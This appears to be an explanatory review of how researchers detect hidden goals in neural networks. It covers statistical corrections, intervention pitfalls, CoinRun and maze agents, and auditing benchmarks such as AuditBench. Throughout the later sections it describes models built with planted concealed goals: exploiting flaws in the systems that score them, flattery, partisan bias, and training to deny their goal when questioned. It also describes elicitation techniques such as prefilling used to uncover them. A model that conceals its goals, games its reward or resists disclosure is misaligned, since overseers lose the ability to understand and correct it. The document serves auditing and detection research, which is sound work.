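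The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Enkhbayar writes that it doesn't assume normality, but it does require the copies to have the same distribution as the originals. The copies came from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whereas a sparse feature's activity is never negative and usually zero. A feature related to sentiment can also fail to pass for lack of data, so the result doesn't justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 features carry no information about sentiment.

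Because of the 1 in the numerator, the fraction can't fall to 0.1 unless at least ten features pass. If only five features related to the goal, a search at a 10% rate would almost always report nothing, however strong the evidence for each.

The method would fail on CoinRun for a different reason. It counts a feature as related only if the feature adds information that the other features lack. If the features for the coin and the end wall always have the same value, neither adds information that the other lacks, so the method should report neither.

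### Forty-three features of concealment

An independent researcher applied the Bonferroni correction to a question much closer to hidden goals. The model was a public replica, based on Llama 3.3 70B, of the one Marks and colleagues built with a planted goal. The data contained 3,573 prompts, each with one response that concealed the goal and one that confessed it. The researcher ran each response through the model, averaged the layer 50 activations over the response's tokens, and converted the averages into 65,536 features. After the correction, 43 features differed significantly between the two kinds of response.

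When the researcher averaged over the whole conversation, including the prompt and earlier turns, the effect disappeared. This is understandable, because the prompt is the same for both responses and dilutes any difference between them. But the choice of what to average over determined whether the search produced 43 findings or none. The Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of features but doesn't cover the different ways the researcher could have averaged them.

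The researcher then gave the same responses to the original Llama model, which has no planted goal. One feature showed almost no difference there, which suggests that planting the goal created it. Another showed about an eighth of the difference it had shown in the altered model, and another showed half. A fourth, which had recurred across runs without passing the correction, differed more in the original model than in the altered one. Some of the features therefore track how concealing responses are worded, regardless of the model. The feature with half the difference, for example, was often active on answers that opened with praise for the question and then deflected. The correction gives good reason to think these differences are not due to chance, but it can't show that they concern a hidden goal.

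The published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Only 54 features had p-values below 0.001, although 65,536 tests of unrelated features should produce about 66 by chance. Most features were probably never active on these responses, in which case far fewer tests took place. One of the five features listed as passing has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the cutoff. The 43 features are best treated as candidates. The search that found them was not hypothesis-free, because the data were already sorted into concealment and confession.

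### Choosing and testing on the same data

Corrections assume that the researcher counts every feature searched. A common mistake is to pick the most promising feature and then test it alone on the same data, without a correction. Even if none of the 65,536 features is related to the behaviour, the largest difference among them will exceed 4.4 standard errors in half of all searches. A single test of a feature with a difference of 4.4 standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

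Neuroscientists call this double dipping, which *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) defines as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, shows a simulation in which a brain region responds equally to conditions A and B. Researchers who choose the region because it responds more to A than to condition D find a difference between A and B at p < 0.01, because the selection favours places where random noise raised the response to A. When they choose the region using separate data, the difference disappears.

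The mistake can be harder to spot when it involves grouping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no overall effect of a treatment on a set of neurons, then divide the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons seem to become more active and the active ones less so. This could happen without any treatment, because neurons that were quiet partly by chance tend to move back towards their average. Picking the levels where an agent acted most strangely, then measuring its features on those same runs, risks finding the same kind of false effect. One of the 2020 CoinRun researchers raised a similar objection to selecting features and measuring their influence on the same moved-coin levels.

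The remedy for false discoveries is to select hypotheses with one part of the data and test them with another. This is easy to set up when a simulator can generate new levels, but harder to stick to than it sounds. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between preliminary plots and preliminary statistics until they lose track of which came first.

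### Why the winners look too good

Even when a feature is real, the search that finds it will usually overestimate its strength, because features whose measurements are too high by chance are more likely to pass. In simulations, *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* found that significant results overstated the true difference by a factor of about 1.4 when statistical power was 0.46, and about 1.8 when it was 0.22.

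A stricter correction makes the exaggeration worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out for brain imaging. In the example above, a real feature has a true difference of 2.8 standard errors but needs a measured difference of 4.94 to pass Bonferroni. The real features that pass have an average measured difference of about 5.3 standard errors, or 1.9 times the true value.

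This can ruin a follow-up study. Suppose a researcher trusts the estimate of 5.3 and collects just enough new data to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, which is only 28% of the original amount. The test then has about a 32% chance of detecting the real difference, so about two out of three real features would fail to replicate. A failed replication from such a small study is weak evidence against a candidate, and the follow-up should be at least as large as the original search.

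### Choices that nobody counts

The number of tests in a search includes every analysis that someone tried and abandoned. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices in such experiments, including the prompt, the model, how the model samples its words, when to retry, how to parse the answers and which metric to report, and emphasises that these choices multiply. In a goal search, trying four layers, five sets of prompts, two ways of averaging and three metrics in every combination makes 120 analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one would be 99.8%. The analyses overlap, so the true figure is lower, but researchers can correct for the abandoned analyses only if someone recorded them.

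Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter for the GPT-2 small circuit that completes a sentence with the recipient's name. The study ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. The settings included how to score the network's connections, how to disable them, which metric to use and how large a circuit to keep. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how many parts the circuit had.

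Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, was that the behaviour came mainly from the early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, was that it came mainly from the late layers. The metric mattered most, but even combinations with the same metric led to different statements 59.4% of the time. The random seed, which determined the prompts used, made almost no difference, so a team that repeated its analysis with new seeds could have thought its result was stable.

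Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the circuits were not arbitrary. Mahale studied one model and one task, and the results may be better or worse elsewhere. But the circuit for that task is one of the most thoroughly examined in any language model, and researchers looking for an unknown goal would have much less to check their choices against.

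If researchers record their choices, they can correct for them with little extra data. Applying Bonferroni to 100 analyses of all 65,536 features would take about 31% more data than correcting for one analysis. Some teams also fix their decision rules in advance. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) lists the rules set before testing alongside the outcomes, including one effect recorded as "not shown" and one planned comparison that was never run. Other people can more easily count an investigator agent's attempts, because its logs list every experiment it tried.

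### Searching networks that have no goal

A direct way to measure false discoveries is to run the whole search on a network that can't contain what the search is looking for. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of places they tested.

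*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a copy of the language model BERT that had random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these weak correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction doesn't address that. The activations of a random network still contain information about which words are in the text, and the probe can use it.

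To tell what training added, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained network with B random ones. If T is the result for the trained network and T₁ to T_B are the results for the random ones, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b: T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Every layer of a trained BERT model predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies. A probe recovered the locations of places from the final layers of trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, significantly better than from copies with random weights.

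This test does not combine well with the Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value it can give is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ for a single feature would take more than 1.3 million random networks. A goal search could avoid this by comparing only the highest score in the trained network with the highest score in each random one. Twenty random networks would then be enough to reach p < 0.05.

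Sparse autoencoders have had similar trouble with this kind of control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from Pythia models and from copies with random weights. In the larger models, the labels for the two sets of features scored about equally well. But features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words at every depth, while those from the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers.

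The random-network control may work better for game-playing agents. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that text already consists of rare, meaningful units, which a random network preserves, while useful chess concepts don't have to appear in the input in that form.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but held some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels described their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively for detecting named concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Korznikov and colleagues attribute some of the restricted autoencoders'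 performance to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of features a few will match almost any concept by chance.

The result is less damaging than it looks from those numbers. The best-performing restricted version let each direction move as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful one, compared with about 0.02 typically between two random directions in this model, so that version had learned a good deal. When the directions stayed completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

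Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying for anyone looking for a rare goal. They built activations from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed the activations well, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly always the most common ones. A statistical correction can limit the false findings in a dictionary, but it can't add features the dictionary never learned.

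Random networks are also a weak baseline for identifying goals. An untrained CoinRun agent can't finish a level, so a feature that beats the random networks may reflect jumping skill as easily as a proxy goal. Telling the two apart requires a competent agent without the proxy as a reference model, which is hard to obtain when the agent under study was trained from scratch.

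## Confirming that a candidate is the goal

Without a clean reference model, a researcher can still test a candidate on the agent itself. Correcting for many tests only makes it unlikely that the candidate arose by chance. To count as a confirmed proxy goal, it should meet three requirements:

1. It predicts what the agent does in new proxy-distinguishing environments, and the researcher writes the prediction down before running them.
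2. Changing its representation inside the network changes what the agent pursues and leaves the agent's skills intact.
3. Rival goals do worse on the same tests.

The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and an intervention can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to any goal. If the agent has only a habit, the intervention has to target whatever in the network produces the habit.

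### Predicting what the agent will do

A successful prediction means little without a baseline. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Always predicting "reaches the cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple model based on the distance from the cheese to the corner, and on the straight-line and walking distances from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes, which removes a little over a third of the errors. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance, so cheese that looks close seems to attract the agent. The best-supported candidate is therefore conditional, roughly "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise go towards the corner".

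Lack of skill can look like a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text grids. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, so a wrong turn in a hard grid is weak evidence about the model's goal. In grids with a useless key, the model reached the exit 98.9% of the time but picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the exit and one contained a key. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and it succeeded less often than in otherwise identical grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). "Collect keys" would be a poor description of this agent's main goal, but the two-route grids suggest that the key influences its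 choices.

For some tasks, a score for the proxy is hard to write down. In the keys-and-chests maze, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead used the average number of keys the agent carried. No proxy-distinguishing level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing them.

Animal researchers use reward devaluation to separate goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes this test, in which an outcome that used to be rewarding stops being so. If water in a maze moves to a new place and a rat soon stops running to the old one, researchers take this as evidence that the rat was pursuing the water. A network with frozen weights can't learn that the coin has moved, so the equivalent test in CoinRun would be to move the coin and train the agent for a short further period. An agent that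 pursues coins, and has learned that they are at the right-hand end, should adapt faster than one that just runs right. To judge whether an agent adapts quickly, we would need agents of both kinds for comparison.

### A candidate that passes one test and fails another

A candidate can fit evidence from both behaviour and the network's internals and still not be the policy's goal. In CoinRun, "reach the end wall" explains both why the agent runs past a moved coin and why its value estimate peaks just before the wall, but the policy does not pursue that goal.

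When the wall was permeable, Langosco and colleagues saw the agent run through it all 114 times, which refutes the candidate goal of reaching the wall. Even an agent that sought the wall but overshot it nine times in ten would have only about a six-in-a-million chance of doing this, if the runs were independent.

The same result doesn't rule out the goal "reach the far right edge of the level". A level where the agent must first go left to reach that edge would distinguish this goal from "move right", but an agent that gets stuck there may do so only because it never learned to run left.

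By contrast, intervention supports the maze agent's cheese goal, since swapping the cheese-tracking channels can redirect the agent. But the goal does not fully explain the agent's behaviour, because the agent did not reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related argument that success on test tasks supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at what the researcher cares about. For goals, this means scoring every candidate on the levels where the candidates predict different actions. Adding levels where they agree raises all the scores, including those of wrong candidates.

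### Why a correlation does not fix an intervention's effect

Researchers shortlist most candidate features inside a network because their activity rises and falls with a behaviour. They then try to change the behaviour by changing the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the correlation does not generally determine the effect of changing the feature.

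For example, the "coin" and "end wall" features always have the same value on ordinary CoinRun levels. One network's score for moving right could equal the coin feature, another's could equal the wall feature, and a third's could equal twice the wall feature minus the coin feature. All three scores are 1 when both features are 1 and 0 when both are 0, so ordinary play can't distinguish the networks. Setting the coin feature to 0 while leaving the wall feature at 1 does distinguish them, because the score falls by 1 in the first network, stays the same in the second, and rises by 1 in the third.

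The general theorem is that if an intervention shifts the average activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Narrowing this range requires some other reason to restrict what the network could be computing. The result applies to correlations, differences between averages, rank tests and probe weights.

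A researcher who has the network can get the missing information from the gradient, which is computed from the network's weights and so does not depend on which combinations of features happened to occur.

Guo and colleagues compared predictions from the gradient and from a probe on four language models, each with an existing feature dictionary, using eleven tasks such as naming the capital of a country. They removed features one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Depending on the model, the gradient correctly predicted whether the probability would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of the cases where it changed. A probe did so in 17 to 35%.

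The probe's figure looks worse than chance partly because the probe read only the last position in the text. Many features were active only earlier, so the probe predicted no change for them, and that counts as wrong. But the probes also badly overstated effects. For features selected by a standard statistical search, the effect given by the gradient was typically 3 to 5% of the size the probe implied.

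The ranking of features changed too. In 28 comparisons, the researchers checked whether each method ranked the feature with the largest steering effect first. The gradient did so 16 times, the discovery statistic three times and the probe once. In one example, which they picked after seeing the main results, a model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

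Gradients predict effects reliably only for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activity, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. The study also measured the probability of one answer, which is quite different from what an agent pursues. In a goal search, it makes sense to use correlations to produce a long list of candidates, use gradients to shorten it, and then run the intervention at the strength that matters.

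### Trying to change what an agent pursues

One researcher tried to change an agent's goals by editing its activations. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, crafts tools and fights monsters. The researcher trained probes on the agent's activations to predict which goal or intermediate goal it might be pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the game's raw observations were about as accurate, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make the next sensible step clear. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue different goals.

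Transplanting weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on other rewards, such as one for killing cows, and moved a small share of the altered weights into the original agent. Moving 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to do as well as the copy on the new reward. The researcher interpreted this to mean that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals, rather than a general planner that could be directed at any goal.

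I'm cautious about treating the transplant as confirmation of a goal. The transplanted weights had just been trained on the new reward, so the transplant may have added the goal. The experiment shows how little of a network has to change to alter its behaviour, but it doesn't show what the original agent was pursuing. To test that, a researcher would have to find the weights that make the agent pursue its existing goal, weaken them, and check that the agent stopped pursuing that goal while still surviving and crafting as well as before.

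Probe directions sometimes work. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to find plans in the activations of a Sokoban agent, and intervening on those plans changed the agent's behaviour. Comparing a probe trained on activations with one trained on the raw observation, as in the Craftax study, is a quick way to check whether the network has computed anything beyond what is on the screen.

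A change in behaviour must also go in the right direction. *ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot control networks, includes an experiment that replaced part of a network's internal state with the state from a run with a different instruction. The robot's joint commands changed by 0.030 radians (root mean square). But the commanded position shifted towards the other instruction's target by only 0.56 millimetres relative to the original target, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 1.299. The swap therefore affected the network's output, but there was no good evidence that it changed the network's goal.

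The results for the maze agent were more mixed. Mini and colleagues could often redirect it by editing a single activation, but it was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner. On small mazes, they scored how likely the agent was to walk straight to the chosen square, and the average was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Placing real cheese there worked better than either, so they concluded that the network must have other cheese-seeking parts they hadn't found.

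Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. After subtraction, the agent often behaved as if it did not see the cheese, so the edit may have changed its perception rather than its goal. The result is still evidence that the agent pursued cheese, because an agent indifferent to cheese would not have changed course when it stopped perceiving any.

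### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states with three common techniques, including reconstruction by sparse autoencoders. The departure from natural states is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway the network never normally uses.

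The misleading case can look exactly like success, as in this example based on one in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A network has three hidden units. Unit 1 copies the input but has an output weight of 0. Unit 2 is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. Unit 3 copies the input and has an output weight of 1, so the input affects the output only through unit 3.

Suppose a researcher runs the network with input 0, then with input 1, and copies into the first run only the part of the second run's activations that lies along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. Both units become 0.5 and the output rises to 1, as it would if the researcher had replaced unit 3. To check this result, the researcher drops unit 1, which affects nothing, and repeats the copy along unit 2 alone. Unit 2 is 0 in both runs, so the output no longer changes.

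Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. They then trained a search to find the direction that best switched a model's answer between "he" and "she". For pathways that showed up as unusual activity in individual units, 81 to 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. The distance between the edited state and the nearest natural states was worse than chance at detecting these false successes.

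A better test restricts each later neuron to the range it shows on natural inputs and checks whether the answer persists. This scored 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, for the pathways with visibly unusual units. It scored much lower when every neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions failed the test. This is only partly reassuring, because the test detected no more than 2.6% of the planted cases with odd combinations. Results from any method that searches for the most effective direction deserve more suspicion than results from one that copies a state from a real run.

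Such a search can also find effects that are too large. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied a small language model judging film reviews. Replacing only one learned direction of the model's final state with the corresponding part from an opposite review changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole state.

To a first approximation, the effects of separate parts provably add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has an effect of 3 and the whole has an effect of 1, everything else must have a combined effect of −2. The excess in the experiments came mostly from a training objective that rewards ever larger effects, and training the direction to match the network's own effect removed most of it. Copying the whole state takes no training and gives an upper limit for comparison. The maze edits pass a similar check, since they moved the agent less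 than real cheese did.

An edit can also damage an agent's skills, which can be mistaken for a change of goal. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 features in each of four language models and measured how consistent the effects were and how many other features were disturbed. Statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours', partly predicted which features would have consistent effects and disturb few others. However, the best predictor differed between models, and choosing features this way both improved consistency and reduced disturbance only in GPT-2.

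A more direct check for a game-playing agent is to run the edited agent on levels where the rival goals coincide. If it no longer finishes those levels, the edit has broken something. The buzzsaw edits in CoinRun are a good model because they made the agent fail more often at buzzsaws but hardly more often at other hazards.

Finally, removing a component can have little effect even when that component matters. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with the recipient's name, three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from their separate effects.

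The method measures the effect of removing each head, first in the intact network and then with the three main heads already removed, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. It scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that later components switch on when a signal is removed. When they gradually weakened a signal in four language models, the contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly. Most of the 68 had been opposing the signal all along, and removing it released that opposition. Seven of the ten later heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit fit this account.

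On either account, seeing no change after removing one suspected part of a goal is poor evidence that the part is irrelevant. A researcher should weaken the part in steps, then remove it together with anything else that responds to the weakening.

### The methods side by side

For each way of proposing a goal, the table gives the lowest-effort test that could show the proposal is wrong. Several of these tests have precedents, but few of the precedents involve a goal that the researchers did not already suspect.

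| Method | What it outputs | What is still a guess | Cheapest test that could refute it | Whether published work ran that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-feature search | Labelled features, ranked | That the agent pursues what the label names | Hold the feature at a high value and see whether behaviour changes as the label predicts | Yes for robot movements, by Ahmed and colleagues, but not for a goal |
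| Value attribution | Objects or places that raise predicted reward | That the policy seeks them too | Move or alter the object and watch the agent | Yes, by Langosco and colleagues, with the coin and the end wall |
| Inferred rewards | One or more reward functions that fit the behaviour | Which of several equally good fits is right | Put the original agent where the rewards favour different actions | In part: Sapora and colleagues trained new agents on the inferred reward |
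| Comparison with a reference model | Features, directions or words that differ | That the difference drives the behaviour, and that the reference lacks the goal | Add the difference to the reference model, or remove it from the target | Yes, by Wang and colleagues, for misbehaviour they already knew about |
| Training-data attribution | Ranked training examples | What the top examples have in common, and whether they caused the goal | Delete them, retrain, and compare with deleting random examples | Yes; for most habits Rosser and Lee tested, random deletion worked as well |
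| Comparison across generated environments | Levels where two agents act differently | Which object or place explains the difference | Change one thing at a time in those levels | In part: *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze |
| Translation of activations into text | Sentences about a network's state | That the sentences are true and that the network acts on them | Use the sentences to predict how an edited input will change behaviour | Yes; in *Would this change your answer?*, they did not improve predictions |
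| Investigator agents | A written hypothesis with supporting experiments | That no rival fits as well | Have someone who has not seen the reasoning design a test that includes rivals | In part: Li and colleagues checked two conclusions on separate photographs |

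## Blind tests on models with planted behaviours

A confirmation test can rule out one candidate goal, but it doesn't measure how often a method proposes the right one. To measure that, investigators have to use the method on models with planted behaviours without knowing what the behaviours are.

Such a test avoids the hindsight that weakens the maze study. It also allows a fair comparison of tools, because investigators can use different ones on the same model. The model must actually have the planted behaviour, or we can't learn anything about the method from a failed search. Some of the models should also have no hidden goal, because otherwise an investigator who reports one in every model gets a perfect score.

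### The 2025 auditing game and its replication

In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four human teams their model, whose concealed goal was to exploit flaws in the systems that score chatbots' answers. According to *AuditBench*, three of the teams discovered the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, while the others also had its weights and training data.

With only four teams, it is hard to tell how much each kind of access contributed. A human team can take the test only once per model, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start each attempt without that knowledge, and Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent made the test repeatable on the same model.

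Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could try methods on it. They began with the original documents about 52 scoring flaws, then replaced the original model's reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, a simpler method in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other. In each pair, the favoured answer exploited more of the flaws. Finally, they trained the model to resist questions about its goal. The model also exploited five flaws left out of the answer pairs, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits, although the documents had described those five too.

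The replica almost never confessed its goal in conversation, even to a questioner who knew it. Marks and colleagues had also tried making the original model write the user's next message, which brought out the scoring flaws in 1.2% of samples, and making it continue a text that described the assistant from outside, which brought them out in 11.4%. Both methods almost never worked on the replica.

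The researchers learned more from a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary Llama. They looked at the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's turn, and one of them was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether it was quoting a country's population, adding needless decimals or recommending a film. A feature shared by such different habits could point to a common goal. In ordinary Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual label would have misled an investigator. The researchers also knew the list of flaws when they recognised the pattern. They did not run a game with the replica and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

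### How AuditBench works

Testing a method on one model can't establish whether it works in general, so AuditBench provides 56 models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

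The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on a mix of 3,000 ordinary conversations and 3,000 in which another language model acted out the behaviour. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that tests had found the behaviour in PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers rewrote the confessions to remove the admissions and used them to train the models not to confess. The gentler training method used only the rewritten answers. The harsher one, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to do. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

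The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools.

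Three of the tools change how the agent gets text out of the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes a message as though it were the user. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also came in an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. The table gives success rates averaged over all 56 models.

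| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Answers from the target while steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

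Each run allowed ten guesses, which makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but the comparison between tools is fair because the limit was the same in every setting. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) applies a stricter rule to models that play the same fictional PRISM-4, requiring the auditor to commit to one behaviour or conclude that there is none.

The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the models, and the published results include the behaviours planted in those models. This could favour the tools slightly over plain chat.

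### Where the tools helped

The tools that read the target's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. Among models given the gentler training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned from conversations.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that is sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. The researchers then gave it the most active features from 50 general prompts, after filtering out those that seemed incoherent. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent asked the model about AI policy and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.

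If the features had made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 1.5% of the time. With 56 models to pick a case from, one such gap could easily be luck, though luck is less likely here because the features were about the right subject. Other tools did better on this model. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each did so in 15.

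Internal tools did not help with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. With assisted user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the model had learned from documents, and in 14 of 16 when it had learned from conversations. When the model wrote the user's part, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

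Harsher training against confession, using KTO, removed most of these gains. The agent did 3.5 percentage points worse with the internal tools than with plain chat on document-trained models, and 3.8 points worse on conversation-trained ones. On the conversation-trained models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The agent's average success rate across all the tools was 22.2% on those models, compared with 51.3% on document-trained models with the gentler training.

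Assisted text completion kept working on document-trained models, with success rates of 86.6% after the gentler training and 82.6% after KTO. This is probably because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to write more of them when it completes raw text. The document-trained models therefore raise the 58.0% average considerably.

### Whether the behaviour was there to find

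A failed audit counts against the investigator only if the target model shows its planted behaviour. All 56 Llama models showed theirs more strongly than ordinary Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter test, with criteria fixed in advance, to 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to be more common than in ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the whole 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models passed. Using only those 7 ensures that every target shows its behaviour, but it also makes the audit easier because the remaining behaviours are the conspicuous ones.

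A target can also have behaviours that nobody meant to plant. In the first version of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The models learned to continue past the end of their own turn and invent a reply from the user. The researchers found this in 20.3% of 11,060 investigations, almost all with KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment, and the success rates above are from the retrained models. In the most affected model, the share of test answers with an invented reply fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

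An investigator who had reported the invented replies would have been right about the model but still marked as failing. AuditBench acknowledges a similar problem with quirks that were already in Llama. Because nobody chose these behaviours, finding them might be the most realistic part of the exercise for someone searching without a prior guess.

### Why good evidence did not become a right answer

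AuditBench also tested each tool without the agent. A language model that knew the planted behaviour read the tool's output and judged whether it was strong evidence. The researchers found three reasons why some tools did well on this check but did not improve the agent's success rate.

The agents often used the tools badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. The assisted version reliably brought out some document-trained behaviours, but agents with the unassisted version succeeded on these in only about 15% of runs. Agents with prefilling often began the target's answer with words it would probably have written anyway. The assisted tools did better mainly because they did this work for the agent.

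A tool could also lead an agent away from questions that would have worked. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Petri still helped with some behaviours. Successes rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, but fell from 60 to 37 on models that care strongly about animal welfare. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

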